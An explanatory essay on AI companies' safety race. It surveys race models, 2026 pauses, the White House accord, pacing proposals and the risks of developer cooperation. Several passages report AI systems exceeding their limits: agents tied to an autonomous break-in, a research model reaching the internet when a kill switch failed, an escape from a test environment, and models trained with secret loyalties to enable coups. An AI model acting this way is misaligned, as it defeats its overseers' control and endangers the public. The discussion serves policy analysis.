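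Delay helps only if safety researchers learn useful things in the extra time. If they learned nothing, going slower would only prolong the time spent with dangerous systems, and even labs under a common rule wouldn't slow down. Faster safety research doesn't solve the problem by itself. If researchers learned 25% faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the labs' original speed, but the labs would then speed up and raise it to 66%.

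Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if they published every capability finding immediately, since none could get ahead. This is compatible with the 2013 result, in which teams learn how good their rivals are but can't copy them. The calculation leaves out foreign rivals and people who might misuse what the labs publish.

### Would rivals slow down without a rule?

A company may keep racing even if it expects the race to end badly. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), this happens once the number of firms passes a certain level. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so a firm that drops out gives up the chance of winning and gains very little protection. Dziuda suggests in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that this is why firms race although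 the expected value of success is negative. It could also explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

The same researchers expect that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals will slow down too. Gan is less optimistic. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with what each lab would have without it, and they speed up if the prize is small. With three labs, the threshold is a prize three times as large as what each lab would have without it. Gan assumes a prize of exactly that size, so a small slowdown by one lab doesn't change the others' pace. If one lab slows down more, the others also slow down, but by less.

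Firms that can watch and respond to each other may do better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, the leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

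"Low" here means low for the firms. A disaster costs them only their future profits, so they may race at a level of danger that everyone else would consider unacceptable.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Slow detection has the same effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 2013 model gives the opposite result because its teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. Real developers release models repeatedly and respond to each other's releases, so I would give the newer result more weight in judging whether developers can all keep to a slower pace. The older model would better fit a final sprint in which developers have no time left to respond.

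Competition can also make companies too slow. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms choosing between releasing a product now and testing it first. Each may hold back so that the other takes the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. But if being first brings a large enough advantage, both may release too early. In some cases, each firm rushes only because it expects the other to, which the researchers call a race driven by "fear of missing out".

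Two developers are more likely to rush to release their products when the products are similar. Being first is worth most if both products turn out to be safe, since an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway, and similar products are more likely to both be safe. They are also more likely to both fail, so the similarity that encourages an early release could also make the resulting disaster larger.

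### Why companies underinvest in safety

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, yet they don't all skip safety tests. In 2019, Askell and colleagues explained this by saying that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, for several reasons:

- Customers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is, so they can't pay more for a safer one.
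- The developer may not know either, and may be overconfident.
- Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, including future generations.
- A company can't pay more than it owns. If it is worth $1 trillion, a disaster that costs $100 trillion hurts it no more than one that costs $1 trillion.
- Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

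Liability also works only after harm has happened and only if courts can still enforce it, so it is a poor defence against a catastrophe.

Competition adds to this by making time more valuable. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate anyway. In the notation of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a company that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability $p$ should cooperate if

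$$pR+(1-p)S > pT+(1-p)P.$$

Each factor changes one part of this inequality.

| Factor | What changes |
|---|---|
| High trust | $p$ rises: each expects the other to cooperate |
| Shared upside | $R$ rises: both gain more from being careful |
| Low exposure | $S$ rises: being careful alone costs less |
| Low advantage | $T$ falls: there is less to gain from cheating |
| Shared downside | $P$ falls: a race is worse for both |

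With the earlier payoffs of $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, a company should not cooperate, however much it trusts its rival. But if liability for unsafe products lowers $T$ to 2, it should cooperate once it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If customers also reward the careful company enough to raise $S$ to 0.5, the threshold falls to 33%.

Close competitors have more to gain from cheating, so Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when several companies are near the front.

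### Does safety sell?

These models mostly assume that safety slows a company down, but it can also attract customers, since a business won't want an agent that deletes its files. If customers' preference for safer products makes up for half of the ground a team loses by taking precautions, the leader in the first example can raise its safety to 0.8 without losing its lead, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.

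This works best for failures that customers notice and that hurt them. A customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, or for tests of whether AI systems would collude against their developer. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, expects that companies' strategies for making money could raise or lower demand for safety and security.

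The advantage of being first may also be smaller than assumed in the models. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research, and that AI development may have no finish line. But Choi and colleagues list several ways an early lead could grow. A company with more users gets more data, customers find it hard to switch, and a company with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster. This last effect matters more as AI does a larger share of AI research.

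### Can talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh are often cited for the concern that describing AI development as a race can itself do damage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites their 2018 work among studies suggesting that such talk may undermine cooperation on responsible AI. In the 2013 model, it could do so by raising enmity or by convincing a leader that its rival is closer than it is.

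Something like this happened with nuclear missiles. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. It still built more than 1,000 by 1965.

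In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object to the view that a country should race no matter what its rival does. They argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race, so a country that speeds up to protect itself may end up in more danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and make it harder to cooperate on safety research.

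Better communication between firms could be enough to stop a race in a stag hunt, or where firms rush only because they fear missing out, but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei makes the case for Anthropic by arguing that competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A careful company publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its good practices attract talented staff, which pressures rivals to adopt the same practices. When candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

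This is plausible for inexpensive practices that employees can see. The pressure is weaker for expensive precautions, and especially for going slowly, since many researchers also want to work on the most capable models. The evidence is the company head's own account, and he doesn't say how often rivals changed their practices.

Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that the strategy of trying to lead responsibly works best for a company that is already ahead, although being ahead speeds up the whole field. In the two-team model, suppose a careful company starts 0.2 behind the leader, with an enmity of 0.5. If it catches up to within 0.05, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If it overtakes the leader and pulls 0.3 ahead, it can maintain a safety of 0.6. Trying to lead responsibly can therefore raise the risk while the race stays close.

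He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If he is right about how bad that would be, enmity towards those states should be high, but in the model, high enmity makes a close race against them more dangerous. By November 2026, he was asking for laws to limit the pace of development, which suggests he no longer expects good examples to be enough.

### What has rivalry done so far?

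The clearest public evidence that competition has reduced safety work comes from people inside or close to AI companies. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models, down from months, and that people familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

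Both cases fit the models, but neither proves that competition weakened safety work. Leike blamed products rather than a particular rival, and a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. Rivalry does change priorities. In December 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources away from planned products. But this doesn't show that OpenAI cut safety work. The July 2026 incident is also weak evidence, because neither official account attributes OpenAI's missing safeguards to pressure from a rival.

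A better test would compare how long developers spend on safety checks, or how much computing power they give to safety research, before and after a rival releases a stronger model. Outsiders can't easily do this, since companies don't regularly publish either number.

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment in which pairs of people competed in a simplified race. Players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

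People often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90%, and they didn't choose it significantly less at 90% than at 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had just done so, but their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, though this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

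The researchers looked for the effects of rivalry only after their planned tests, on the size of the risk and people's attitudes to it, had found nothing. Every player faced a competitor, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the developer's rivals and everyone else.

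## What have developers agreed to, and have they slowed down?

In most of the race models, developers would accept a slower pace only if the others did too. In September 2026, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. By early December, the companies had made no public agreement to slow down, although they had made several smaller promises to each other and to the US government.

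These announcements differ in whom they bind. A statement binds nobody, and the table leaves statements out. A unilateral act is something one company does or promises to do. In a voluntary accord, several companies make the same promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it. A binding duty comes from a law, so a regulator or court can punish a company that ignores it.

| Start | Commitment or duty | Applies to | What it requires | Formal penalty |
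|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's law SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publishing plans for managing catastrophic risk and reporting serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| August 2 | Enforcement of the EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
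| August | White House testing framework | Companies that opt in | Government tests before release | None |
| August 18 | OpenAI's first pause | OpenAI | Stopping some training for two weeks | None |
| September 12 | Anthropic's pledge | Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company | None |
| September 20 | OpenAI's second pause | OpenAI | Stopping its most advanced training until October 1 | None |
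| September 29 | White House accord | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits | None |
| December 5 | Joint statement on cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | Withholding details of weaknesses | None |

Neither of the two laws limits how fast a company may train more capable models. US consumer law, which forbids deceptive practices, could penalize a company for claiming safeguards it doesn't have, but it doesn't limit the pace of development either.

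### Promises before 2026

In July 2023, seven US companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and sharing information about risks. That month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. The Seoul agreement was closer to a promise to stop than anything the companies signed together in 2026, but each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether a model exceeded them. In a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI listed the White House commitments as an existing building block of a safety framework.

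### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier developers, is dated July 2026 and lists 1,171 signatories. Earlier counts are lower because people kept signing. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the total as of July 28, eight days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They didn't ask anybody to slow down. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which Gan's model of three racing labs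 also predicts.

Several signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, could influence their own companies' pace. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter would create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

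Common knowledge is useful if the developers are in a stag hunt. After the letter, senior researchers at different companies could know that their counterparts wanted the option of slowing down, and that their counterparts knew the same about them. But no company signed, and the signatories who added comments spoke only for themselves, so companies still had little reason to expect their rivals to act differently.

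### OpenAI's August pause

In early August, the White House reviewed a narrower, voluntary testing framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Companies can submit an advanced model for government tests up to 30 days before its public release. Testing could delay a release, but the company can keep training its next model in the meantime.

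On August 18, OpenAI paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident as background, along with preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

Press reports differed on how much training OpenAI had paused. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) was more cautious. Axios reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The narrower account is more likely to be right, since OpenAI had a new flagship model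 ready soon afterwards.

OpenAI had launched that flagship as GPT-6 Astra by September 11 (24 days after the announcement). Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand was so high. The pause may have given OpenAI time to improve its safeguards, but it can't have delayed the model by much.

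The shortage of computing power also makes OpenAI's later conduct harder to interpret. A company that can't serve all its customers may slow its training to free up chips, and to outsiders this would look the same as caution. Siddiqui relays a Bloomberg report that Altman told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

### September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12, shortly after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. Amodei proposed three steps:

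1. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such an agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

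Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, which doesn't by itself slow development. The evaluators are there so that any later promise about pace can be verified.

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make the models safer. In Gan's model, a shared delay of at most 12 months removed a little over a third of the risk, so a single year could help a lot and still leave most of the danger.

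Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because Chinese projects that didn't slow down would otherwise pull ahead. His plan therefore allows only a short slowdown if the lead is small, unless China agrees to slow down too.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI and hadn't joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

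Altman went further than Musk and Hassabis, who had endorsed a direction without promising anything. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. He also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

How much these endorsements reveal depends on the companies' incentives. In a stag hunt, a company that says it will slow down if others do has little reason to lie. In a prisoner's dilemma, it gains from persuading its rivals to slow down even if it doesn't plan to do so itself, so its statement is much weaker evidence of its intentions. The companies also had a political motive. Members of Congress were demanding action, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause, and Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public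 may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a critic of slowing down, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know they were after favourable regulation or an election-season stunt. But failing to do so wouldn't prove bad faith, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to slow down alone.

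An action that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of restraint than a post. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. So the delay did not cut the company off from the money it needed to keep racing.

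### Safety work between rivals

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at a briefing in Washington that by mid-September OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report). He compared the collaboration to the aviation industry, where competitors have shared safety work for decades, and said that collective safety outweighed the need for an antitrust exemption.

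The comparison works for sharing findings about accidents but not for agreeing on pace, since airlines that share crash data don't agree to fly less. If real developers respond to shared safety breakthroughs by taking fewer precautions, as the leader did in the two-team race, cooperation on safety research can't replace an agreement on pace.

### The White House accord

Kitson reports that President Trump had sharply criticised proposals to restrict AI and dismissed warnings of existential threats as fabrications. But on September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI in general, and he signed an order the same day telling federal agencies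 to use the term.

The document, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is quoted at length in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
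- **An internal team.** Its job is to make sure that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models become more capable. They accepted that turning the measures into law over time may make sense, and said they were committed to the measures whether or not that happens.

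The four layers don't limit the pace of development, so a company can satisfy all of them while training as fast as it likes, provided it keeps running the checks. In a race, expensive checks might still slow a company down a little, and a shared minimum would then reduce the advantage of skipping them.

That works only if rivals can tell who is keeping the promise. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the agreement states no repercussions for a company that breaks it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. A company could weaken its controls for months before anyone outside noticed. In the earlier repeated game, slow detection made cooperation harder to sustain even though players could punish cheats, and the accord provides no way to punish them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump,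 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

The auditors resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed 17 days earlier, but the accord doesn't require that they have ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated the matter as settled and said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

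No Chinese developer signed, and Trump soon rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But his government took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help contain an accident or prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't require either country to slow down.

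### OpenAI's second pause

When Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI had already stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says it paused this work from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

This was a bigger step than the August pause because it covered the most capable models, not just some of their training. But developers' other work continued. On the day of the accord, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant.

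OpenAI published its new safeguards on November 18. Models now train without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The company also built a system that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports. OpenAI set these rules itself, so it could also relax them.

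Both pauses followed an alarm and ended within about two weeks. They were more like stopping work to fix a problem than the long, shared slowdown that Amodei had in mind. Such a pause can still prevent a disaster, and the company gives something up to make it. But in Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three labs doesn't change the others' pace, so short pauses at one company would do little to slow the field.

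### Amodei's November proposals

In his second essay, Amodei turned from voluntary steps to proposing federal legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pacing of frontier AI development. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

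By then, Anthropic had started to carry out its September pledge by working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also announced further voluntary actions, which he called first steps towards following the proposed law and hoped to formalise over time. Until a legislature passes a similar law, Anthropic can choose how far to follow the framework, and other companies have no obligation to follow it.

Amodei didn't want a weak federal law to replace stronger state laws. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm. These positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and lawsuits, which counts a little against Sacks's suspicion that the company wants rules for its own benefit,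 though they would also burden its competitors.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, supports both positions but objects to the strategy behind them. He thinks Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race towards better safety practices, and that this pushes its rivals into both races. He considers this a bad trade because even the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can encourage good practices without being in first place.

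Anthropic's releases that month give the objection some support. On November 9, it released Claude Fable 5.2, which took the lead on several rankings of public models. Holding the model back might only have left the lead to OpenAI, and Anthropic could reply that no common limit existed. Its own proposals are meant to solve that problem, but in the meantime the release gave every competitor a new model to beat.

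### A joint decision to withhold

Anthropic and OpenAI's most concrete joint restraint of the year was to withhold details of cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. Their December 5 statement did not name the affected algorithms or disclose the methods the models had used. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards, for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Each company brought forward its own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

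Some of this has outside support. The Record reported in December 2026 that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. The agency saw no immediate threat.

Neither company faces a stated penalty for publishing early, but this arrangement is much easier to keep than a slower pace would be. If one company published its method, the other would know within hours, whereas extra training could stay hidden for months. The companies also lose little by withholding the method, since both could announce the discovery and take credit for it without revealing how it worked. And both use the internet that the affected algorithms help to protect, so publishing early would put both at risk.

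Withholding the methods helps only temporarily, because another developer or a government could find the same weaknesses. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too. The delay gives defenders time to change their encryption, but it doesn't slow the development of the models that made the discovery possible.

### Did the pace change?

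The public evidence shows no slowdown. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On November 11, its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169 and above the earlier trend. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

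The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 5 points should take

$$\frac{5}{14}\times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}.$$

Astra was still unreleased on August 18 and on sale by September 11, so the gain took between 59 and 83 days, equivalent to 22–31 points a year. A rate calculated from just two models is very uncertain, but it gives no sign that the best public models were improving more slowly than before.

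The promises and pauses may still have had an effect. Measuring it would require knowing how fast AI would have developed without them, and the old trend may be a poor guide to that. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If capabilities would otherwise have risen by 40 points a year (an invented number), a rate of 30 would be a slowdown of a quarter, even though it is more than twice the old trend. If they would have risen by 30 anyway, the same rate would mean no slowdown.

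OpenAI's two pauses were also too short to show up. Together they lasted about 25 days. Even if they had stopped all progress at the company for that time, the loss at the old rate would have been

$$14\times\frac{25}{365} \approx 1 \text{ point}.$$

At 30 points a year, the loss would have been about 2 points. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the August pause covered only some training and researchers could keep working on other things. The record came from Anthropic, which had not taken part in either pause.

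The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the promises have slowed development. Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after Amodei's first essay and 41 days after the accord. Developers plan models and start training them long before release, so much of the work on the November models was probably done before the promises. Any effect on decisions made in September would be easier to see in the 2027 models.

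The index also covers only the models that companies release, while recursive self-improvement happens with the models they use internally. A developer could slow its releases but continue to advance quickly in private, which would look like pacing but be no safer. It could also release models on schedule while limiting how much of its research AI runs. Much of what internal models do is hidden from the public. The weaknesses described in the cryptography statement, for example, were found by models that the public couldn't use.

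Pacing, as Amodei describes it, means that safety work keeps up with AI development. Companies could meet that standard while moving fast if safeguards improved even faster, and slowing down would not be enough if they wasted the time. OpenAI's offline training and Anthropic's evaluators may have made development safer without slowing it.

The November scores rule out a slowdown large enough to bring the best public models below their old trend. They are consistent with a small slowdown, no slowdown, or faster progress that the promises held back a little. Better evidence would be company data on when each training run started and stopped, how much computing power it used, and how long the finished model waited for safety checks. Embedded evaluators could collect this data, but outsiders would see it only if the companies let the evaluators publish it.

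## When could cooperation between developers make things worse?

The promises that developers made in 2026 were mostly too weak to do much harm. An agreement strong enough to slow AI development could do harm even if every company signed it sincerely. It could keep safety standards low, give every company the same flaw, put a few firms in charge of everybody else, or let less careful developers catch up.

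### Weak standards and silence about incidents

In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls with each other for free, which looked like cooperation for the public good. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had also agreed that none would fit a new device before the others were ready. The carmakers settled without admitting this and promised not to make such agreements.

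Amodei's "race to the top" depends on careful companies putting pressure on their rivals. If the companies agree on how careful to be, that pressure goes away. And if a standard needs every company's consent, the least careful company can veto anything stricter.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. All three companies had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement.

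None of this is an argument against minimum standards. The carmakers had agreed on a maximum, whereas a rule that every developer must run certain tests leaves each free to run more. But a minimum can become a maximum in practice if exceeding it costs a company money and earns it nothing.

Companies could also agree to keep quiet about incidents. Suppose five developers know about a dangerous flaw that all their models share, and each has a 30% chance of deciding to publish it within a year. (The numbers in this section are invented unless sourced.) If they decide independently, the chance that the public finds out is $1-0.7^5$, about 83%. If they agree that nobody publishes without everyone's consent, the chance falls to $0.3^5$, about 0.2%.

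Yet some confidentiality makes people more willing to report mistakes. NASA runs a system that lets American pilots and air traffic controllers report safety problems, and removes their names before publishing anything. Developers could do something similar, provided that a regulator sees the full reports. Otherwise the companies that caused the incidents would also decide who hears about them.

### The same safeguards everywhere

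One flaw in a shared safeguard can disable it at every company, as in the earlier example of ten developers. Ordinary software already fails this way. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Companies don't each need a different safeguard, which weakens the obvious objection that they shouldn't use a worse one just to be different. In the example, all ten used the best system, which had a 1% chance of failing in a given year. Suppose five of them instead use a second-best system with a 2% chance of failing, and the two systems fail independently.

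| | All ten use the best system | Five use each system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected company failures a year | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Chance that at least one company fails | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1% | 0.02% |

Using two systems causes 1.5 times as many failures but makes a failure at all ten companies 50 times less likely. Whether using two is better depends on how much damage five simultaneous failures would do. The benefit shrinks if the two systems share a weakness, which may happen if the same researchers designed them or the same auditor approved them.

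Developers can avoid much of this problem by sharing what they learn about threats and failures without all adopting the same defence. For example, a description of how a model escaped from a test environment is useful even to a company whose environment works quite differently.

### Power in a few hands

Anybody who wants to seize power in a country today needs help from many people. Soldiers have to obey orders, and officials have to keep the government running. Their refusal has stopped coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of those people. They identify three risk factors:

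- **Loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or of a company could replace staff who might refuse orders with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody with access to a model's training could make it serve them while it appears to serve its users. If governments and armies then adopted the model, they would be installing a conspirator.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could have much better AI than anyone else for designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

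Cooperation between developers could make things worse mainly by giving them exclusive access to the most capable models. If the leading companies agree to delay releasing their best models but keep using them internally, progress looks slower to the public while the gap widens between what insiders and outsiders can do. An agreement that also limits training would not widen the gap in the same way. A joint project in which the companies combine their models and computing power would be riskier still, because whoever controlled it would have no rival of similar strength.

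However, a race can concentrate power too. If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and a company that wins outright doesn't need to conspire with anybody. Limiting the pace of development could keep several developers at similar levels of capability. Rivals with access to each other's models could also check them for secret loyalties, and would have a strong motive to find any. Concern about coups is therefore a reason to oppose agreements that keep capabilities inside a small group and to support agreements that let outsiders inspect the models.

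Companies can also gain power in less dramatic ways. Firms that write the safety rules can choose tests that they already pass and that a start-up can't afford. A government may find it hard to refuse firms that negotiate as a group, especially if it depends on their models. Fewer independent developers would then be left to object if the rules turned out to be bad.

### Letting less careful developers catch up

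A slowdown among careful developers gives everyone else time to catch up. In the 2013 race model, a smaller lead also makes the leader take more risks.

The right length for a delay depends on how quickly safety improves and how quickly the outsiders advance. Suppose an outsider's AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the careful group's AI starts at 20% and gets safer with time.

| Shared delay | Chance the careful group finishes first | Risk if it does | Total risk |
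|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 20% | 21% |
| 6 months | 80% | 12% | 17.6% |
| 12 months | 50% | 8% | 24% |

In this case, a six-month delay helps, but a year-long delay is worse than none. Amodei's rule is a simple version of this limit, in which democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

The table treats the outsiders' speed as fixed, which is probably too pessimistic. Developers that are behind learn from the leaders' research and can train their models on the leaders' outputs, so they may slow down when the leaders do. If this slowdown kept the careful group's chance of finishing first at 80% after a year, the total risk would fall to 14.4%. The case for a long joint slowdown therefore depends heavily on how much the developers that are behind rely on the leaders. Each company also has an interest in describing its competitors as careless.

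### How US law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the US Supreme Court has read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output are illegal in themselves, or *per se*. A court doesn't ask whether the competitors had a good reason or whether anyone was harmed, because such agreements are very rarely beneficial.

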